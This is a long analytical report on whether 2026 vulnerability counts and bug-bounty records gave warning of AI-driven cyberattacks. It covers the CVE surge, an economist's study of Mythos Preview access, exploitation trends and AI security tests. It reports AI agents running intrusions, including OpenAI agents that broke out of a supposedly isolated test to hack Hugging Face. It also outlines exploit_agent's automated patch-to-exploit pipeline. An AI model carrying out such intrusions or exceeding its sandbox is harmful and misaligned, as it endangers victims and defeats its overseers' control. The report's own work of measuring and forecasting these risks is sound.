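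The two kinds of count are easy to confuse because the same names appear in both. Researchers used Claude to find several flaws in wolfSSL. wolfSSL also has CVE-2026-3503, which Georgia Tech traces to code written with Devin, an AI coding agent. A single flaw could belong in both counts if one AI system wrote the faulty code and another found it. Georgia Tech's count could rise just because programmers used AI to write more of their code, even if no AI system had become better at hacking.

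## The 2026 surge in published CVEs and its causes

Because credits miss so much of AI's work, some analysts instead track the total number of published CVEs. If AI has made flaws much easier to find, that total should rise whether or not anyone credits the tool. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports in its data explorer *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) that the monthly total averaged about 4,000 in 2025 and reached 17,223 in November 2026.

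| 2026 | All CVEs | High or critical severity | June forecast for all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 | |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 5,326 |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 5,498 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 5,761 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 5,499 |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 5,736 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 5,784 |
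| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 5,593 |

FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, predicted in February that 2026 would be a record year and considered 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs "entirely possible", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*. In June it raised its main forecast to about 66,000, which the actual total passed in September. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by the afternoon of 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning.

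The June forecast failed because it assumed the recent pattern would continue. Jerry Gamblin, one of its two authors, fitted a model to daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026, and growth sped up almost as soon as his data ended. November's count was three times his projection.

Press reports in June said that CVEs were running 46% above FIRST's February forecast, but the size of the excess depends on which February figure is used. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compared the first four months with a forecast of 43,757 for the year. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the February median as 59,427. A third of that is 19,809, so the 20,293 CVEs published by the end of April were only about 2% above it. The count did not clearly depart from expectations until the summer.

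Growth in the total then slowed from 14% in October to 1% in November, when the number of high and critical flaws fell by 6%. Some of that fall may disappear, because 1,493 of November's CVEs still had no severity score, compared with 866 of October's. The slowdown also doesn't mean that AI stopped improving, because people still have to check and publish most of these flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that a dip in the count often means people were ill or on holiday.

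### New entries for old flaws

A new CVE can describe a vulnerability that was already known. In the first four months of 2026, most of the growth in published CVEs came from two organisations that were expanding their catalogues.

GitHub, which can assign CVE identifiers to flaws in the open-source projects it hosts, published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. Gamblin attributes this to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to flaws that previously had only GitHub's own identifiers. The count also rose from 26 to 837 at VulnCheck, which assigns identifiers to flaws that no other authority has claimed.

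GitHub and VulnCheck together published 4,339 more CVEs than in the same months of 2025. By Epoch's count, the total for all authorities rose by 4,323, so the increases and decreases at the other authorities roughly cancelled out. For example, Patchstack, which specialises in plugins for the website software WordPress, published 1,391 fewer, while Chrome and Mozilla together published about 300 more.

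The spring totals mostly reflect cataloguing, so they do not prove an AI surge. AI may still have played a role, since Gamblin does not say how many of GitHub's additions were old flaws, and maintainers also use GitHub to publish flaws that AI has just found.

Cataloguing is a much weaker explanation for the months since. Gamblin projected that GitHub and VulnCheck would together publish 10,800 CVEs from May to December. At that pace, they would account for about 11% of the 85,793 that all authorities published from May to November. They may have exceeded his projection, as nearly every other authority did, but explaining most of the growth would have required many times the number he projected.

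The rules on who can publish CVEs have also changed over a longer period. According to the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, published records grew partly because the CVE Program let more organisations issue identifiers. Linux gained that authority in February 2024 and then assigned CVEs to thousands of bug fixes. Changes like these make it hard to compare 2026 with a year such as 2022, but they can't explain why the monthly total tripled between April and November.

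Batch releases distort CVE counts over short periods. On 25 March, authorities published 619 CVEs, compared with an average of about 170 a day that spring, because Patchstack, Linux and Apple all released large batches. A few such days could noticeably raise a monthly total of around 4,000, but they matter less for a total of 17,000. Batching also changes only publication dates, not the number of flaws.

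### Does it help to count only large software makers?

Epoch also publishes a narrower count of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. It includes GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products and leaves out VulnCheck, so the two big cataloguing efforts don't affect it.

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the most CVEs the 21 organisations had published in a month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July, about five times the old record, according to Epoch AI.

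Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* criticises analysts who pick a set of CVE-issuing authorities, add up their CVE counts and declare an AI spike. It tested the 100 most prolific authorities individually and found that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, and that growth in the overall total accelerated in October 2022, before AI could have been responsible.

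The criticism is fair, but it is weaker now that the total for all authorities has more than quadrupled from its 2025 average. A few large authorities can produce a surge by themselves, even if most of the 100 stay flat. Oracle's monthly count rose from about 28 flaws before April to about 719 from June to September, according to Mosk's study of all the CVEs published since 2024.

Missing severity scores also distort the count of high and critical flaws. Epoch uses the rating from the authority that published the flaw, or a third party's rating if there is none. In January 2023, only 29 of 2,062 CVEs lacked a score, but in August 1,003 of 2,474 did. The number of high and critical flaws therefore fell by 36% between those months, even though the total number of CVEs rose by 20%.

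Later changes to scores and records can also alter the figures for past months. Epoch AI originally reported that June's figure was more than 3.5 times the previous high. It then revised the previous high from about 440 to 490, which lowered the ratio to a little over three.

Poleg points out in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that the US National Vulnerability Database rates a roughly constant number of flaws each month, however many there are. A chart based on its ratings would stay fairly flat and could hide the surge. Poleg instead used the ratings that 20 vendors gave their own flaws, and found that high-severity flaws rose from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 in July 2026, while critical ones rose from 63 to 703. His counts began to climb in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

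Changes in scoring are therefore a reason to distrust small differences, but they are unlikely to have caused a fivefold rise. High and critical flaws made up 41% of all CVEs in 2025, over 57% in August 2026 and 46% in November, so the extra flaws were not mainly trivial.

### Better models or more searching?

If most of the growth since April reflects real discoveries, it may have come from models getting better at finding flaws or from people spending far more on searching. Both happened in April 2026, when Project Glasswing gave its members a stronger model and up to $100 million in free usage.

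Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in June. Epoch first looked at the ability to write exploits. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into an index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

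Some people had reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch attributed these reports partly to testers using an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks that were too easy to separate the models. Mosk cites results from the US government's AI testing centre on ExploitBench, a harder test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

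Discovery was harder to judge because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still difficult enough to be useful. Epoch instead used the CVE counts of its 21 organisations, which were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But older models might have found the same flaws if someone had spent as much money running them.

Epoch gave two reasons to take that possibility seriously. AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the Mythos Preview scan of curl had found only one minor vulnerability. Neither reason is conclusive, since recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, and other AI tools had already searched curl.

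Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities but that earlier models were too, so its advantage on a fixed budget was unclear. Epoch thought the main gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The evidence for better judgement now looks mixed, because maintainers later often disagreed with Claude's severity ratings, though Mythos Preview may still have judged severity better than older models.

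The finding about exploits matters more for anyone using CVEs as a warning sign, because the CVE total barely measures the skill that most clearly jumped in April.

### Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms

Mosk, an economist, used the launch of Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. Some firms got Mythos Preview early and others could not get it at all, so the difference between them should help to show what access to the model did. The study works like this:

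1. The firms with access are the twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, plus IBM, which joined in May.
2. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled firms from all of its models in September 2025, so none of them could join.
3. Mosk counted the flaws published in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, which gives six months on either side of the launch.
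4. Mosk then compared how much the two groups had grown. If something unrelated to Mythos raised everyone's counts by the same percentage, the comparison would cancel it out.

The raw averages show the idea:

| Flaws published per month | Before launch | After launch | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average firm with access | 29 | 116 | 4.0 times |
| All Chinese firms together | 157 | 193 | 1.2 times |

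If monthly flaw counts for the firms with access had grown only as fast as those for the Chinese firms, they would have averaged about 36 instead of 116.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, with access raising disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. It is lower because it measures each firm's proportional growth and weights all firms equally, so CrowdStrike, which had almost no published flaws, counts as much as Microsoft. An alternative calculation in the study gives more weight to firms with more flaws and implies that access roughly tripled disclosures. This alternative is better for explaining a surge in the total, while the main estimate better reflects what access did for a typical firm.

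With only 13 firms in one group, one or two unusual firms could have produced the result. Mosk left out each firm in turn, and the estimated increase stayed between 100% (without Google) and 139% (without the Linux Foundation). As a further check, Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened in April 2025 and found no effect.

The extra flaws look like new discoveries rather than a backlog firms had held back. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. This evidence is only suggestive, because a firm that finds its own flaw may not reserve an identifier until the fix is ready.

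At the firms with access, flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled, and so did memory-safety flaws. The increase therefore went beyond the kinds of flaw that XBOW's validators and Google's memory checkers could easily confirm. The largest rise, about two and a half times, was in flaws that could do the most damage.

### Is the comparison fair?

Anthropic's Glasswing partners, which it did not choose at random, are among the world's largest software makers. They might have adopted AI faster than Chinese router makers even without Glasswing. Five Chinese firms account for about two-thirds of the flaws in the comparison group, and the top two, Tenda and TOTOLINK, both make routers.

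Mosk tested this in several ways. The partners and the Chinese firms had followed similar paths in the months before the partners got access. Allowing the partners their own long-term growth trend reduced the estimate from 120% to about 100%. Replacing the Chinese firms with 26 large firms from elsewhere, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, reduced it to about 40%, though the evidence for that figure is weaker. This last test covered only two months, ending in May, because some of the 26 may have received Mythos Preview when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. That left little time for the effect to build up, and it was also smaller at first in the comparison with Chinese firms.

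Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's older models either, so the gap may partly reflect access to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the model estimated a 57% rise from February and a further 63% rise from April. This split probably understates Mythos Preview's effect, because the launch partners were already using it in March. In the version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws, nearly all of the increase came after April.

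China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Since 2021, firms there have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and nobody may publish the details before a fix is ready. Because the study compares growth, the rules are not a problem if their effect stayed the same throughout. But if China started to hold back more flaws after April, the Chinese count would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, which would be a serious problem.

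Mosk reasoned that under a clampdown, Chinese firms would have published fewer of their own flaws, and a larger share would have come out through independent authorities, which don't need the firms' cooperation. Instead, the firms' own publications rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the independent share barely changed, from 63% to 61%. More independent researchers also received credit for flaws in Chinese products. Mosk acknowledges that none of these measures could detect flaws that China kept out of every public database.

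The study counts published flaws, and firms may know about many more. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that rate, it would take nearly two years to publish the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners reportedly found in the first month. The effect on discovery was therefore probably larger and earlier than the effect on CVEs.

The partners received a better model, a share of up to $100 million in usage, and a strong public reason to search their code at the same time, so none of these checks separates the effect of the model from the effect of the money. Mosk's estimate covers the combined effect of all three. Isolating the effect of capability would have required giving some firms the same budget for an older model.

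### What outside researchers did

Outsiders, including independent researchers who had no access to Mythos Preview, reported three times as many flaws at the 13 firms, up from about 18 per firm each month to 54. The number found by the firms' own security teams rose eightfold, from 4 to 32. This faster rise is the best evidence that access to the model mattered, but outsiders still account for more of the total increase (42%, against 32% for internal teams). It is not known who found the remaining flaws.

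Some of these outsiders work for organisations that had the model, including Anthropic. But the number of flaws reported by unaffiliated individuals also tripled. These individuals must have used publicly available models, searched harder, or both. Most of the increase among outsiders came from people with no credits in 2024, which suggests that many newcomers joined the search.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Some had worked mainly on the 13 firms' code and others had hardly touched it. Compared with what other researchers' reports would predict, a researcher who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Such a researcher was no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

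Outsiders probably looked elsewhere because the firms were now finding their own flaws first. The 57% decline is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical researcher who had specialised in those firms. Mosk also found signs that the decline had begun before the launch.

Even a small shift of this kind makes the CVE totals harder to interpret. When researchers move to a firm without access to Mythos Preview, that firm's count can rise because of the model, even though neither the firm nor the researchers have used it. Comparisons between firms with and without access therefore probably understate the model's effect.

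### More flaws, but no clear rise in exploitation

Mosk found no sign in the first few months that the increase in disclosures helped attackers, who learn about a flaw when its maker publishes a fix. Before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms.

The share of flaws exploited fell because the 13 firms were publishing many more that attackers left alone. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's new flaws within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. With numbers this small, Mosk could rule out a doubling of exploitation but not a moderate rise or fall.

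The extra flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a widely used system for predicting how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers may have had more usable flaws than they had time or reason to exploit.

The result also covers only 13 firms, all with unusually good tools. Across all software, Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

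### How much of the surge is due to better AI?

By Epoch's count, all authorities published about 4,550 CVEs a month in the six months before the launch and 9,540 in the six months after, a rise of nearly 5,000. Mosk's main estimate implies that Mythos access accounted for roughly 470 of the additional CVEs a month, or 9%. The version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws implies roughly 800, or 16%.

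Between a tenth and a sixth of the increase can be tied with reasonable confidence to early access to Mythos Preview, and part of that share is due to the free usage. Even the entire rise at the 13 firms, whatever its cause, is less than a quarter of the total increase.

AI in general was probably responsible for much more than the 470 a month in Mosk's main estimate. Mosk's method removes any growth that the Chinese firms shared, and they had capable AI tools of their own. It also leaves out the other organisations that received Mythos Preview in June, and everyone who used other models. Oracle's increase alone was about as large as Mosk's estimate, and it is not publicly known whether Oracle had Mythos Preview or what else it used.

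Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told reporters that AI was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". That is plausible for the growth since May, which cataloguing, scoring and batch releases don't explain well. The flaws also came from many organisations that had little in common except access to better AI tools. But his claim is an expert's impression, not a measurement. Even if he is right, better AI may not be the cause, because thousands of people running last year's model for the first time would also produce a surge.

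A fairly simple experiment could separate the two. Someone could run an older and a newer model on the same code, with the same budget, and have the maintainers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. Epoch found no such public test in June. Until there is one, the CVE total is good evidence that AI-assisted searching has become common and productive, but only weak evidence of how quickly models are improving.

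## Whether these signals came before real attacks

A leaderboard win or a surge in CVEs is of little use as a warning if the attacks have already begun. The table below lists the main public signals alongside the main reports of attacks in which AI did much of the hacking.

| Date | Signal | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Big Sleep finds its first real flaw, in SQLite | |
| June 2025 | XBOW reaches first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard | |
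| November 2025 | | Anthropic reports a spying campaign run mostly by an AI agent |
| January 2026 | OpenSSL publishes twelve flaws that AISLE found | |
| March 2026 | Anthropic reports 22 flaws in Firefox | |
| April 2026 | Project Glasswing begins | |
| May 2026 | | Google reports that criminals had an exploit for an unknown flaw, probably made with AI |
| July 2026 | New CVEs run 69% above the June forecast | OpenAI discloses that its own agents broke into another company |
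| August 2026 | | Earliest known attacks with ARTEX, an AI hacking framework |
| September 2026 | | AI-assisted attacks begin a "marked rise", according to Britain's cyber agency |
| November 2026 | New CVEs reach 17,223 a month | Google reports attackers' AI finding and exploiting flaws without human help |

Most dates in the last column show when an attack was reported, so the attack came earlier. The August and September dates show when officials say the attacks began.

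### The first AI-run attacks

In the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an AI agent carried out most of the tasks, from scouting targets to stealing data. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible, and the case was one of the first of its kind. The essay describes another case as more typical, in which one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025–2026. AI scouted hundreds of servers and sped up work on the exploits, but the attacker directed every stage.

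Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available.) The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that AI had helped because the script was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

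The first known zero-day exploit that criminals made with AI used a logic error, in which a developer had written an exception that trusted something it should not have. XBOW's validators could rarely confirm such flaws, so its leaderboard score barely measured them.

OpenAI's agents came closer to autonomous offence in July 2026, though nobody had intended this, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were running without their usual safeguards in a test that should have been isolated. Carrier Management (2026), which carried a Bloomberg story on the year's vulnerability figures, reports that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

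Meanwhile, criminals began attacking real victims with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. According to an FBI alert cited in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), these attacks date from at least August, and their targets include finance, government, healthcare and energy.

Google's researchers also found an exposed server with a more automated system, called exploit_agent. When the maker of a popular web application announces a fix, the system works as follows:

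1. It compares the code before and after the fix.
2. It looks for the flaw that the fix removed.
3. It writes an exploit for that flaw.
4. It runs the exploit, which can still work on sites that have not installed the fix.

Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". But "discovery" here means working out a flaw that the maker has already fixed, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. The server also held data stolen from victims.

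### How much warning each signal gave

How much warning these signals gave depends heavily on which attacks a forecaster cares about. The next table compares four signals with Anthropic's report and with the first known ARTEX attacks.

| Signal | Anthropic's report, November 2025 | First ARTEX attacks, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's first place, June 2025 | 5 months' warning | 14 months' warning |
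| Twelve OpenSSL flaws, January 2026 | 2 months late | 7 months' warning |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | 5 months late | 4 months' warning |
| CVEs far above forecast, July 2026 | 8 months late | 1 month's warning |

XBOW's win came before both attacks. It came five months before Anthropic reported the spying campaign, but the campaign had already begun by then, so the actual lead was shorter. The CVE surge gave almost no warning of either attack.

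The evidence doesn't show that leaderboards give 14 months' warning. There has been only one large wave of AI-run attacks, and everything that happened in 2025 came before it. To trust an indicator, a forecaster needs to have seen it rise a similar length of time before several waves, and to know how often it rose without a wave following.

Even XBOW's win wasn't an early sign of AI-assisted attacks in general. CSIS cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had listed growing evidence of AI use in real attacks among the main developments of the previous year.

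Discovery signals were best at anticipating attackers' own discovery of vulnerabilities, which took much the same skill. Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw 19 months before Google reported the criminals' zero-day, and XBOW topped the US leaderboard 11 months before that report. But no one could tell from these signals when attackers would make such a discovery.

### How often attackers exploit flaws that AI found

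Of the 1,061 flaws on VulnCheck's list of AI-assisted discoveries, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, by the time Garrity published his report in July 2026. He compared this with 1.4% for all flaws and concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited.

But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws first seen exploited in the first half of 2026 (495) divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. Garrity's full report shows that 148 of the 495, or 30%, had been public for at least a year.

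A fairer comparison would use only flaws published in the same half-year. There were roughly 35,000 of those, and attackers exploited about 200 (0.6%) within 31 days. Another 156 of the 495 were between 32 days and a year old, and some of those must also date from early 2026. Even if all of them did, the rate would be about 1%. At these rates, attackers would have exploited between 6 and 11 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, not 14.

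AI-found flaws may therefore be somewhat more attractive to attackers than Garrity's comparison suggests. The evidence is weak because 14 is a small number and the list may include older flaws that attackers had longer to exploit. Garrity counted one exploited flaw out of 126 from Anthropic's open-source scans.

There is good reason to expect a higher rate. Google reported that half of the flaws AI had probably found let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google thinks this is largely because people point AI agents at important systems.

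An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let an attacker run commands without logging in. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more did so within a week. The AI discovery came before the attacks, but probably because attackers learned where to look from the disclosure. A leading indicator of AI hacking is supposed to capture a different process.

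### Whether exploitation rose

In July, Bloomberg reported no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, despite the surge in CVEs. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said the numbers didn't support the "doom and gloom prophets".

Later figures look worse. These counts come from news reports on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The VulnCheck baseline comes from the company's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

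| Exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's count | 884 | 495 (January–June) | Up 12% |
| Google's count | 127 | 141 (January–August) | Up 67% |
| Google, zero-days only | 8 a month | 11 a month | Up about 40% |
| Google, flaws it rates High Risk | 28 | 75 (January–August) | 4 times as many |

The last row is the most worrying, although Google assigns those ratings itself. Google also counted 22 zero-days in August, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

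The sources disagree partly because they count different things. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and mostly in WordPress plugins. The US catalogue is much narrower. It included only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its decoys, which are machines made vulnerable on purpose. The catalogue's flat count is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, although it could still show a rise if it always missed the same share of flaws.

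Exploitation may also have started rising before the CVE surge. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. VulnCheck's figures for exploitation within 31 days were flat over the same period, so the increase may depend on which flaws Rapid7 included.

In VulnCheck's data, newly exploited flaws rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while CVEs rose 45%. Google's 67% rise is closer to the growth in CVEs. Epoch counted roughly 80% more CVEs per month, on average, from January to August 2026 than in 2025. Even so, Google saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. There are four plausible explanations for the gap between discovery and exploitation, and more than one could be true.

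### Did defenders get there first?

The companies that make the software found many of the new flaws themselves. Google's own staff and tools found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update in July. If users install the update before anyone else discovers those flaws, attackers gain nothing from them. Mosk's study of the firms with early access to Mythos Preview found no clear rise in exploitation, which fits this explanation.

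It works less well for n-days, flaws that already have a public fix. Subtracting zero-days from Google's totals suggests that attackers exploited two or three n-days a month in 2025 and six or seven a month in 2026. Google suspects attackers are using AI to study fixes and quickly turn them into exploits, as exploit_agent does. Finding a flaw first protects only people who install the fix, and publishing the fix makes everyone else easier to attack.

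Defenders' early success may therefore explain why zero-days rose only modestly, but it can't explain the growth in n-days.

### Are the attacks still to come?

Garrity's data end in June, before most of the surge. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the big AI bug-hunting programmes had hardly started. Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's equivalents followed in May.

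Exploitation also takes time to appear in the records. Among the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in early 2026, the median gap between publication and evidence of exploitation was 80 days. At that pace, a flaw published in mid-November would appear in early February 2027. The median was 120 days in 2025, so attackers may be speeding up, but with an 80-day gap, much of the exploitation of the autumn's flaws will not be in the records yet.

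If attacks are only delayed, an unusually large number of flaws published between July and November 2026 should appear in the exploitation lists during 2027. If they don't, the surge in discoveries mostly produced flaws that attackers didn't want or couldn't use in time.

### Do attackers need new flaws at all?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI frameworks were new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the rise to cheap open models, illegally resold access to other models, and widely available hacking frameworks. These tools search quickly and exhaustively, and can run without breaks. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

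Many intrusions don't involve a software flaw. According to CSIS, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

State-linked groups also use AI on flaws that other people have found. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published CVEs and test exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude containing more than 85,000 old cases from WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, to help the model reason like an experienced bug hunter. Bug bounty records may therefore help improve attacks as well as forecast them.

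This is the best-supported of the four explanations because it fits both the slow growth in zero-days and the fast growth in reported AI-assisted attacks. It implies that counts of new flaws are mostly the wrong signal. But the skill of finding flaws may still matter. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw by studying a recent code change, and exploit_agent also starts from a code change. A model that gets better at Big Sleep's task will probably get better at exploit_agent's, even if attackers never use the flaws that earned the model credits.

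The criminals' two-factor exploit also shows that some attackers want new flaws. Google had reported an AI-made zero-day by May 2026. CSIS argued the same spring that worries about such zero-days were misplaced, which was reasonable for most attacks but not all.

### Could successful attacks go unseen?

Some attacks come to light late. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in its review of 2025 that its figures might not include all zero-day exploitation and could change as people discover past incidents. VulnCheck (2026) notes that evidence linking a flaw to a particular attacker or to ransomware often becomes public months after an investigation, if at all.

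Even when victims notice an attack, they may not know that AI was involved. Google recognised the two-factor exploit by its style, which a careful criminal could have changed. Google learned of exploit_agent because the operator left a server exposed. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from careless attackers.

Google and the NCSC both say that AI frameworks are, for now, noisy and fairly easy to detect. Ransomware gangs also have to announce themselves to get paid. Hidden attacks are therefore more likely to be spying than extortion, and they probably can't account for most of the gap between discovery and exploitation. That could change, as Google expects the tools to become stealthier and the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect if their makers prioritise stealth.

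### Comparison with direct tests

Forecasters can also test directly whether AI can attack a network. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for this purpose, with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute's researchers estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

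Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an industrial-control simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

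The test measures skills that bounty records leave out, including moving between machines and recovering from mistakes. Every model also faces the same network. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both had a limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit can't explain the difference between their scores. The average number of steps completed is also useful because it can rise long before any model finishes.

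The result came in April 2026, four months before the first known ARTEX attacks and five months before the rise that the NCSC reported. The delay may reflect the time open-weight models (models that anyone can download) take to match closed ones. Criminals can run open-weight models without a company's safeguards, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's estimate that they trail closed models by four to seven months. On that estimate, open-weight models would reach the April level between August and November.

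The match is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence. The attackers that autumn mostly exploited simple weaknesses, which doesn't require a model that can finish all 32 steps. Some also had illegal access to closed models. Like the CVE surge, the April result came too late to warn of the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

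A direct test also stops being informative once models pass it every time. The institute spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end | $429 |
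| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

Zero Energy went from impossible to routine within a few model releases, and the institute now needs a harder test. The test had no active defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than intended. But $168 is less than a quarter of what FireCompass spent per accepted bug bounty report, even on the most favourable reading of its budget.

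Tests on real software leave more room to measure progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

### Forecasts and safety thresholds

Officials have used vulnerability counts loosely in public warnings. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. On 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented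 rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials cited the surging number of vulnerabilities as evidence, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The June warning proved accurate, as AI-assisted attacks began to rise about three months later. Horne's warning was right about the direction, but his agency said three weeks later that the rise had begun in September, before he spoke. The agency hasn't published a count that would show whether the rise is unprecedented.

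Google executive deSouza (2026) made a similar prediction earlier, in April, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. He predicted that AI would eventually make software harder to attack, but that there would be a "critical window of risk" in the meantime. Events since then fit the prediction of a risky period, but it would have been hard to prove wrong because it included no date or number.

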